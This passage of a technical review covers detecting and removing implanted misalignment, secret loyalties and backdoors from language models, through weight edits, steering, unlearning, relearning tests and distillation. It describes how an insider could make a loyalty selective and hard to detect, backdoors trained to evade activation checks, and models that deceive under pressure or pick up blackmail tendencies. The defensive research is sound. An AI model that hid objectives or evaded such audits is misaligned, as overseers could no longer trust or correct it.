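Those models had learned the knowledge in pretraining, which spreads related concepts over many shared parameters. A defender with a good reference checkpoint at least knows which weights changed during the suspect period, though after long post-training that may be nearly all of them.

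An edit can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to its target. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines models edited to comply with any request by removing the direction that controls refusals. It tests them on decisions that give them nothing to refuse, and the unedited models refused none of 10,800. The edit still shifted how optimistic the models were and made them use fewer words that express uncertainty. It also made one model family sound more confident and the other less. Developers therefore can't assume that an edit's side effects on one model will be the same on another.

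### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied disposition that researchers have trained into a model without a trigger. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The models therefore seem to have learned something about what sort of character they were, as well as how to write insecure code.

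Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such a fine-tune makes use of a structure that the model already has. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the method for finding the structure required no misaligned model:

1. Have the model answer a question about medicine, finance, sports or code under a neutral system prompt.
2. Run the model over this same answer twice. One time, a system prompt describes the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance. The other time, it describes a writer who gives carefully cautious guidance.
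3. Average the activations over the answer in each run and subtract one average from the other. The words are identical, so the difference reflects what the prompts said about the writer.
4. Repeat this for 12 questions and 24 layers, which gives 288 difference vectors for each subject. Keep the four strongest directions among them.

This produced a four-dimensional persona subspace for each subject, in a space of 5,120 dimensions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120). Writing-style subspaces built the same way overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap isn't specific to persona. But about 82% of the structure shared by the persona subspaces lay outside the style subspace.

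Nadaf then added the main persona direction to the untouched model's activations at layers 18, 24 and 30. When the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation, 45.4% of the answers were misaligned, and nearly all were still coherent. A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers. So the model could already behave this way before anyone fine-tuned it to, and an attacker would only need to make it do so more readily.

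It is less clear that fine-tuning on insecure code works this way. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two steps shared, and a step on ordinary chat pointed more closely towards misalignment than a step on insecure code did. By the end of training, the models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the models trained without it.

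### Three edits that did not work

Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the disposition out of the weights. All of them used the same operation as NEEDLE's simple edit,

W′ = W − U(UᵀW)

where the columns of U are the directions to remove. To measure the effect, Nadaf compared how likely the model found a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. The difference between their log-probabilities is the misalignment margin. The edited models did not generate any answers of their own, so the results show changes in probabilities and not in how often the models misbehaved.

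One edit tested whether the disposition to be misaligned could be separated from the ability to portray a bad character, which a model needs for writing a villain's dialogue. Nadaf extracted directions for both and removed the part of the disposition's direction that lay outside the ability's from six matrices of the untouched model. That part made up at least 98.6% of the disposition's direction, which suggested that the two were separable. But the edit lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 and the corresponding margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The difference between these drops could easily be chance, but the edit clearly did not affect the disposition alone.

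Another edit came closer to what a defender would do. Nadaf took three published adapters that had made the model misaligned through bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Each had raised the misalignment margin by about 30. For every matrix the adapter changed, Nadaf split the weight difference into a persona part and a remainder:

ΔW = U(UᵀΔW) + [ΔW − U(UᵀΔW)]

and subtracted the persona part. In none of the three models did this reduce the broad misalignment reliably more than the narrow behaviour the adapter had taught. Where the two effects clearly differed, the narrow behaviour weakened more.

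The persona part made up only 0.3% of the weight change, so subtracting it unsurprisingly had little effect. U combined four persona directions from each of three layers, twelve in total. Twelve random directions out of 5,120 would account for about 0.23% of a matrix's squared size. If Nadaf's figure is also a share of squared size, the persona directions accounted for little more of the weight change than random ones would.

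More than 0.3% of the change may have contributed to the misalignment. Nadaf's explanation is that the model reads the disposition along the persona directions but training writes it through other ones. For example, a changed matrix in layer 10 could add a signal in an unrelated direction, which later layers turn into a shift along the persona directions by layer 24. A defender who finds a direction in the activations therefore can't assume that the same direction in the weight difference is the part to subtract.

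The remaining edit removed all twelve directions from six matrices of the untouched model. Nadaf then added the main persona direction back to the edited model's activations. The misalignment margin began to rise at the same dose as in the unedited model, and rose 1.21 times as steeply. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear.

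That result is less bad than it sounds, because the edit restricted only what three layers write. Later layers could still read a signal that Nadaf added directly, and other layers could still write along the same directions. Since this model had never been misaligned, the experiment shows only that it kept the capacity for misalignment. It does not test whether a trained disposition would survive removal.

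So only the subtraction from the three adapters tested removal in misaligned models, and it used directions that barely appeared in the weight change. Nadaf acknowledges that these failures rule out only one way of choosing the directions. The eight strongest directions that the three adapters shared, which Nadaf calls the write core, might be a better choice. In an ordinary fine-tune on bad data, about 17% of the change to the adapter's output factors lay in this core, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nobody has reported subtracting this core from a finished model.

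Blocking shared machinery can damage a useful skill while doing little to reduce misalignment. When Nadaf prevented a fine-tune from writing into the core, the misalignment margin fell by only 0.54, compared with 0.15 when a random core was blocked instead. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. But the model's margin for portraying bad characters dropped from 9.3 to 3.5. Blocking the random core left that margin almost unchanged, so the damage seems to come from blocking this particular core.

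### Blocking the disposition while the model learns

The persona directions were far more effective when Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model had to learn from the bad data without using them. Nadaf then switched off the intervention and tested the model normally. Models fine-tuned without the intervention gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and those fine-tuned with it gave none, across three training runs and 2,100 answers. Removing random directions in the same way left the rate at 27.5%.

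The intervention also reduced the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach, giving reckless financial advice, from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf describes this as a failure by the standard set in advance, which allowed a loss of at most five points. However, reckless financial advice is itself a form of misalignment, and the same alignment ratings determined both scores. Any intervention that made all the answers more aligned would have automatically lowered the narrow score, so the result doesn't prove that an objective can't be separated from a skill learned with it.

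A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept its behaviour completely under the same intervention, but the scoring practically guaranteed that result too. Nadaf did not test the model's general capabilities after the intervention, so its effect on useful skills, such as programming, is unknown.

Removing the same directions was much less effective after training. Doing so while a misaligned model generated answers reduced misalignment only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Kassem and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with Delta-Crosscoder, where adding a latent caused misalignment more readily than subtracting it reduced misalignment. The disposition may affect the output through several routes once training is over, or the intervention may be weaker then. Nadaf's data can't distinguish these explanations.

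A developer could therefore go back to a trusted checkpoint and repeat post-training with the suspected directions blocked. They would need a good guess about the disposition and a way to extract it from a clean model, but not a list of the poisoned examples. The blocking method also matters. Keeping the weight updates from moving along the persona directions had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think the optimiser compensated for the push. Removing a direction altogether leaves no push to compensate for, and Nadaf's version of this still worked after a second pass through the data.

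All of Nadaf's own results come from one model with LoRA adapters, and nobody had tried to hide the misalignment or to teach the model a new skill along with it.

### Why a loyalty might be easier to separate

Emergent misalignment is a side effect that spreads to nearly every topic, perhaps because the model uses the same representation of its own character everywhere. A loyalty, by contrast, has to distinguish one principal from everyone else, which requires a specific connection between that principal and the favourable behaviour. It might be possible to remove this connection even if the model's knowledge of the principal and the skills behind the behaviour can't be removed.

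The loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built were very specific. They were meant to encourage a user towards extreme actions when the user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician. The loyalty activated in about 70% of held-out conversations of this kind, at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician, and at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user did not hold such views.

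Lamerton and Roger made the models this selective by including training examples in which the model refused to help because the politician was a different one or the user's views did not fit. A model trained without these examples also encouraged extreme actions on behalf of other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. An insider who wants to keep a loyalty hidden has a reason to include such examples, but they might also make the loyalty easier to remove, because they teach the model to separate the loyal behaviour from everything else.

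The loyalty also needed the full set of about 60,000 training examples, while a fixed-trigger backdoor that produced a set sentence worked every time after fewer than 900. The extra training might leave a larger change for a defender to find, but the insider can limit the side effects. Lamerton and Roger penalised their models for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary chat, and afterwards the two sets of predictions hardly differed. Their models' loyalties also depend on a condition that the trainers chose, so they are not fully judgment-based. A loyalty that relied on the model's own judgment of when to act would have a much less definite boundary.

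A detector from July 2026 offers more direct evidence that a loyalty leaves a specific trace. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane compared a loyal model with a control whose training data was identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A linear classifier told the two models' activations apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The direction that identified one loyalty did not identify a loyalty to another principal. This held for two families of small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

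2vane argues that the loyalty must cause the difference in activations, since nothing else in the training data differed. But rounding can also make two runs on identical data diverge, and a classifier might detect that divergence. The divergence would vary between pairs of models, so it could also explain why the direction did not carry over to other principals. Running the classifier on two clean models trained in the same way would settle this. Even if the loyalty does cause the difference, finding it requires a closely matched control, and 2vane used it only for detection.

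The kind of loyalty matters too. 2vane distinguished a constant preference for the principal from one that grows with what the principal stands to gain. The small models had only the constant preference. A model that plans on its principal's behalf would need the second kind, which probably depends more on general reasoning.

How the loyalty was trained into the model may also affect the trace it leaves. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on transcripts, and an insider can choose the training method that leaves the smaller trace.

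### Removing behaviour by further training

A defender who knows what the unwanted behaviour is can also train the model to stop doing it, instead of using subtraction. Further training can teach a model to respond differently to the same input, which a fixed subtraction can't do when two behaviours depend on exactly the same weights.

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) tested this on one behaviour with a trigger and one without. The first was cheating on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint, and the second was broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The paper's method, PEARL, saves examples of the model misbehaving and cuts them off partway through. The model continues from the cut, and reinforcement learning rewards it for recovering. This teaches the model to stop misbehaving after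 it has started, as well as to start properly.

In the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL cut the rate at which hints misled the model from 70.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on questions without hints rose from 45.5% to 58.5%, about the same as before the model learned to cheat. In Qwen3-4B, cheating fell just as far, but accuracy only partly recovered. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, left Qwen3-4B with 0.3% accuracy on questions that contained a hint.

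With the broadly misaligned model, He and colleagues had no hint to build their training examples around, so they used general safety data. PEARL again suppressed the behaviour most, and the misalignment hardly increased when they later trained the model on insecure code again. This is encouraging for objectives without a trigger, but general safety data directly addresses the kind of behaviour that emergent misalignment produces. It might not include examples of a subtle preference for one government.

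*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) examines a behaviour that is closer to a loyalty because it uses knowledge the model has to keep. Two reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, answered a factual question correctly when asked neutrally but gave a false answer under pressure, for instance when the system prompt told them to please the user. Removing the fact would have made the models worse, so Tang and Khanna aimed to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer.

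Training the models to give their neutral answer in the pressured situation removed almost all of the deception, but it also taught them to ignore the situation. They stopped following harmless instructions in the system prompt and no longer kept secrets when asked to. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness, and point out that ordinary capability tests don't detect it.

PACT adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to let it affect the answer. It also mixes in examples of legitimate instructions. Deception on held-out questions fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, while the models followed instructions and kept secrets about as well as before. So a defender can weaken the link between deception and these useful skills without much damage to the skills, although ten steps of training on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception.

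For a suspected loyalty, a defender could pair requests that involve the principal with similar requests about someone else, and train the model to apply the same standards to both. Context blindness would be a real danger, because fair briefings on different countries should still differ. The defender would also have to guess the principal and find situations in which the loyalty shows. Tang and Khanna built their training set from deceptions that the models had committed, but a carefully hidden loyalty might provide few examples.

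### No test on a jointly trained loyalty

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed a secret loyalty, or any other objective without a trigger, from a model that learned it in the same training as a substantial new skill. He and colleagues, like Tang and Khanna, suppressed behaviours that were known in advance, and in neither case had someone hidden a loyalty among useful training data.

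Apart Research's July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties included work on both detection and repair, but it doesn't seem to have produced a successful removal. The research organisation MATS, in *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, lists stress-testing detection and mitigation methods among the research still needed.

Suitable test models are beginning to appear. In *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, ShayanShamsi released models with three and seven billion parameters that favour a soft-drink brand or insist that *Shrek* is the best film ever made. Some of them do so whenever a relevant topic comes up and adapt what they write to the situation. This behaviour is closer to that of a model with a judgment-based objective than to that of a model triggered by a password. However, the stakes are trivial, and the release reports no attempt to remove the objectives.

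The models also need to have learned useful skills worth keeping. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work reported how often a hidden behaviour appeared but not whether the model kept its general abilities.

Lamerton and Roger's diluted models would be a natural starting point. Poisoned conversations made up 3.1% to 12.5% of their training data, and the rest was ordinary chat. The loyalty still activated in 55% to 65% of the conversations meant to bring it out. Researchers could replace the ordinary chat with training in a new skill, such as a programming language that the original model barely knows, and train a clean twin on the data for that skill alone. They could then measure how much of the loyalty each removal method takes away and how much of the new skill it leaves.

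## Testing whether the objective is gone or only suppressed

An edited model can stop showing a hidden behaviour while keeping most of what produced it. A score of zero on the target behaviour meets only the first of the three standards for removal, and only for the prompts the defender tried. To check the rest, a defender should run four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Try to bring out the behaviour with prompts that played no part in building the edit.
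2. Give the model similar requests that involve other principals or other tasks.
3. Read its long written answers as well as its benchmark scores.
4. Retrain a copy on examples of the behaviour, and compare how fast it learns with a model that never had the behaviour.

### Fresh prompts

If a defender tries several scales on a set of prompts and keeps the one that brings the behaviour to zero, the edit is fitted to those prompts and may not work on others. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, an August 2026 audit of models that control a simulated robot arm, used separate tests to choose the scale and to check the result. The researchers made a task vector for each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted one at a time. For five skills, this suppressed the target and left a reasonable share of the others working. The researchers chose the scale for these five using 20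 starting positions, then tested it on 20 new ones, and the target skills failed in all 20 new attempts.

The researchers also reworded the instruction to open the middle drawer. With three new wordings, the unedited model opened it in 80% to 95% of attempts, and the edited model never did. So the edit did more than make the robot ignore one sentence, although they did not search systematically for a wording that would make the edited model open the drawer.

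Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. As a rule of thumb, zero occurrences in n independent prompts give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. A defender therefore needs 300 clean answers to show that a loyalty appears less than 1% of the time, and 30,000 to show that it appears less than once in 10,000 answers. Logit amplification might reveal a remnant with fewer prompts.

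Some prompts should try to undo the edit. In *DUET* (2026), a model told to refuse questions about Harry Potter scored 4.5 on them. Telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised the score to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0. After the researchers trained the refusal into the weights, the same instruction raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The training blocks an easy workaround, but this result doesn't show whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

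For a judgment-based objective, fresh prompts should also cover new kinds of work. If the defender built the edit from policy briefings, the test should include code reviews and hiring advice, where the same loyalty might look different.

### Matched controls

For a suspected loyalty, the obvious controls are the same requests with a different principal. The edit should make the model treat principals equally. Suppose a grader rates the model's briefings from 0 to 10 for how favourable they are, and the suspected government gets 7 while comparable governments get 5. The edit has worked if it lowers the 7 to 5. If it lowers the 7 to 3, it has created a bias against that government, and if it lowers every government to 3, it has changed the model's judgment in general.

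The defender also needs controls that have nothing to do with the principal, and should check each one separately. In the robot audit, each edit should have spared nine skills. On the new starting positions, those skills kept an average of 52% of their original success across the five edits, with 78% for the best edit and 4% for the worst. Four of the five edits reduced success on at least one of them to zero. Someone who tested only the target skills would have counted all five edits as complete successes.

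Subtraction had looked selective for those five skills. Of the other five, three resisted subtraction and two fell to zero along with every other skill.

The outcome also depended on which weights the researchers edited. When they subtracted the drawer vector from only the vision and language weights, success at opening the drawer fell to 0%, while success at placing a wine bottle on a cabinet stayed at 90%. When they also subtracted it from the weights that control the arm, success with the bottle fell to 15%. Three versions of the drawer vector, trained with the examples in different orders and subtracted at the same scale, left drawer-opening at 0%, 5% and 70%.

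The ten task vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.011, and the cosine between two vectors did not predict whether subtracting one would damage the other's skill. A defender therefore needs the controls even when two vectors look unrelated.

Each of these vectors came from a model trained on a single skill. The researchers report that subtracting a ready-made vector derived from multitask training caused broad damage. That result is the closer comparison for joint training, because a post-training difference also combines many skills.

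A random edit of the same size is a useful control for the method. In the audit, a random edit reduced drawer-opening by only 25%, so the real vector's effect depended on its direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Steering along that direction worked no better than steering along random ones, so a direction that helps to detect a backdoor may be useless for switching it off.

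A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone using a suspect model normally wouldn't know the trigger. The team found no single steering setting that disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models.

### Written answers

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Such benchmarks missed similar damage in one of Perin and colleagues' edited models.

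Answer length may explain much of this. Suppose an edit makes the model go wrong on 1% of tokens, and any such error ruins the answer. A one-token answer would then avoid error 99% of the time, and a 300-token solution about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Real models can recover from some errors, so the gap would usually be smaller.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate changes in a model's character. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, steering made a model's open-ended answers less agreeable and more Machiavellian, but the same effects were weaker on a multiple-choice personality test. So the defender should compare long outputs from before and after the edit, including code that has to run and conversations with several turns.

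The defender needs to repeat all of these tests whenever they change the edit's strength or add another edit. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to have these effects, so ordinary vectors may be more predictable. But a similar effect occurred unintentionally in the robot audit, where subtracting two skills' vectors together, each at a reduced scale, left the remaining skills at 10% on average, and subtracting three left them at zero.

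### Relearning

If an edit has really removed a behaviour, the model should need about as much training to acquire it as a model that never had it. In the robot audit, three models were retrained on drawer-opening, and each was given 20 attempts at several points during the retraining. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Model | Before retraining | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
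|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer vector subtracted | 0 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Never learned the skill | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 95 |

After 250 steps, the edited model was back at 85%, while the model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. By 500 steps, the model that had never learned the skill had caught up. A defender who first tested the models at 500 steps would have seen no sign of suppression, so the early measurements matter most.

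Fast relearning points to suppression because a behaviour usually has several parts, and breaking one is enough to stop it. Suppose a model recognises opportunities to help its principal with strength r and acts on them with strength a, and the behaviour's strength is r × a. An edited model with r = 1 and a = 0 and a new model with r = 0.1 and a = 0 both show no loyalty. Now train both to minimise ½(1 − ra)² by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Each step changes a in proportion to r, so the edited model's intact ability to recognise opportunities speeds up the recovery of a. After ten steps, the behaviour's strength is 0.76 in the edited model and 0.02 in the new one.

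The robot comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The model that had never learned to open the drawer seems to have been the starting point for all the skill training, so it would also have lacked the other nine skills, which use the same arm and much of the same furniture. A model trained on only those nine would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers had trained one to measure collateral damage but left it out of the relearning test. They also tested only one skill and one training run, and they describe the result as consistent with suppression, not as proof of it.

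The fair comparison for an implanted objective is a clean twin, a model trained the same way but without the objective. Defenders rarely have one, but they can use the last trusted checkpoint instead. That checkpoint may learn the objective more slowly because it lacks skills from later training, which would make an edit look less thorough than it is. This is the safer error when the suspected behaviour is a secret loyalty.

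Language models trained to forget something often fail this kind of test. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a Llama model with three billion parameters that was trained to forget a set of facts. After retraining on 10% or 30% of those facts, the model also recovered much of the rest. *BLADE* (2026) likewise reports that two recent methods became less effective after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in models before and after unlearning. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

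*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't include it. *Erase or Hide?* reports the same for most of its unlearned models. Ideally, this would not happen to a model retrained without that content. A defender should therefore run the test again with the kind of data the company uses for routine updates.

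Backdoors can return quickly too. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares defences by poisoning the repaired models again. Fifty poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate after two defences that prune, or delete, parts of the network. The attack returned much more slowly after a defence that removes selected directions from the weights. The researchers infer that the attacker had to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. That may be right, but the comparison does not include a model that never had the backdoor.

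### What relearning cannot settle

Slow relearning can be a sign of damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with various methods to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Two versions whose changes were largely confined to that material regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after retraining. Others regained little because their general abilities had collapsed. Without the controls, a defender could have concluded that removal was most thorough in those versions.

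Starting points also matter, because an edited model that still shows a behaviour 20% of the time has less to regain than one that never shows it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves checkpoints throughout unlearning and compares ones with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material. It measures recovery on questions that were not in the retraining data, so memorising a few answers doesn't count as recovery.

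Relearning can also be slow because the defender chose the wrong examples. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that models tend to relearn from fewer examples when those examples have the same format as the unlearning data. If a loyalty was removed with short questions and answers, retraining on long briefings might restore it more slowly than retraining on more short questions and answers. The defender should try several formats and learning rates and judge the removal by the fastest recovery.

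A clean twin already has most of the abilities that a judgment-based objective uses, so it might learn the loyalty almost as fast as the edited model would. In the toy example, this would be like starting the new model at r = 0.9 instead of 0.1. The test would then show little difference between the two, even if the edit had only suppressed the loyalty. The test is therefore probably least informative for the objectives that are hardest to remove.

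Examining the model's internals does not solve this problem. If a direction re-forms after an edit, as Nadaf's persona directions did, that does not necessarily mean a trained disposition survived. Normal-looking activations also do not show that a model is clean. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models that were trained to match a clean model's activations on poisoned prompts.

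The test also requires examples of the behaviour. If the defender guesses the wrong principal, both models may learn the wrong loyalty at the same speed while the real one remains.

### When to stop editing and retrain

A defender should stop editing and retrain from the last trusted checkpoint, without the suspect data, in any of these cases:

- The behaviour can't be brought out reliably even before the edit, so no test can show that the edit worked.
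- No strength of the edit removes the behaviour while keeping every important control above a limit set in advance.
- The edited model relearns the behaviour clearly faster than the comparison model.
- The behaviour returns after an ordinary update.

The defender should choose the limits before seeing the results and keep one set of prompts for a single final check, because after enough attempts some edit will pass by luck. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* recommends separate limits for the target, the average control and the worst control.

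A company can relax the third condition for a minor habit, such as a tendency to flatter, if it monitors the model. The condition should be decisive for a secret loyalty, because an insider who still has access to post-training might need very few new examples to restore a suppressed objective. Those examples would be easier to hide than the original poisoned data.

Retraining also did the least damage in the robot audit. The audit compared several ways of removing drawer-opening, using the same nine control skills and the same new starting positions for each. Success rates are in percent.

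| Method | Drawer-opening | Average control | Worst control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 93 | 85 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 0 | 74 | 35 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent while training on the other skills | 0 | 88 | 35 |
| Retraining without the skill | 0 | 96 | 85 |

Subtraction took less than a second once the vector existed, whereas retraining took a full training run. For a language model, retraining would cost about as much as training a clean twin. By retraining without the suspect data, the company also loses whatever was useful in it and has to replace it or accept a weaker model.

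Those costs seem acceptable for a model that many people will rely on, but to retrain safely, the company must be able to trust the checkpoint, the reward system and the source of the new data, as it would for a clean twin. It must also have found nearly all of the poison, because a simple backdoor needs so few examples that a small remainder could implant it again. If the company can't establish these things, it needs to go back to an earlier checkpoint or rebuild the affected data. It should audit the retrained model either way.

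### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

Another option is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the edited one. The new model learns from the edited model's outputs, not its weights, so it may not acquire abilities that the edit only suppressed.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on small models trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the ability to remove. They first tried an idealised edit, training such a model to match the outputs of one that had never seen Korean. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the edited model relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same pattern. This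 is the clearest evidence that the first three tests can't replace the fourth, since even a near-perfect match in behaviour left the old ability easy to recover.

The method still worked when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model. Students relearned the unwanted ability substantially more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A poor teacher limited the benefit. In arithmetic, the student that resisted relearning least had a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems but only 62% of the wanted ones.

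Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ(student) = (1 − α)θ(edited) + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, β controls their size, and α runs from 0, which leaves the edited model as it was, to 1, which replaces it entirely. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers nearly all the wanted performance. More damage slowed relearning of the removed capability but took more compute to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

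The results were weaker on a real model. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods reached a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student had too little training, since its training text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

For a secret loyalty, the main danger is that distillation copies whatever the teacher still does. Unlike a teacher that never writes Korean, a teacher that still slants one briefing in a hundred gives its student some slanted briefings to imitate, and filtering may not catch them all. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) cites experiments in which political censorship and a tendency to blackmail passed from one model to another through distillation. Such traits can pass on even after researchers remove the documents that obviously display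 them. UNDO's student might also be open to subliminal learning, because it keeps part of the teacher's weights.

Distillation therefore makes most sense for an edited model that has passed the first three tests and failed only on relearning. It is much more expensive than repeating post-training from a trusted checkpoint, because the student has to relearn much of what the original model learned in pretraining. A company that has such a checkpoint and knows which data to leave out should normally retrain from it. Distillation is more useful when no trusted checkpoint exists, or when the company already planned to distil the model into a cheaper one.
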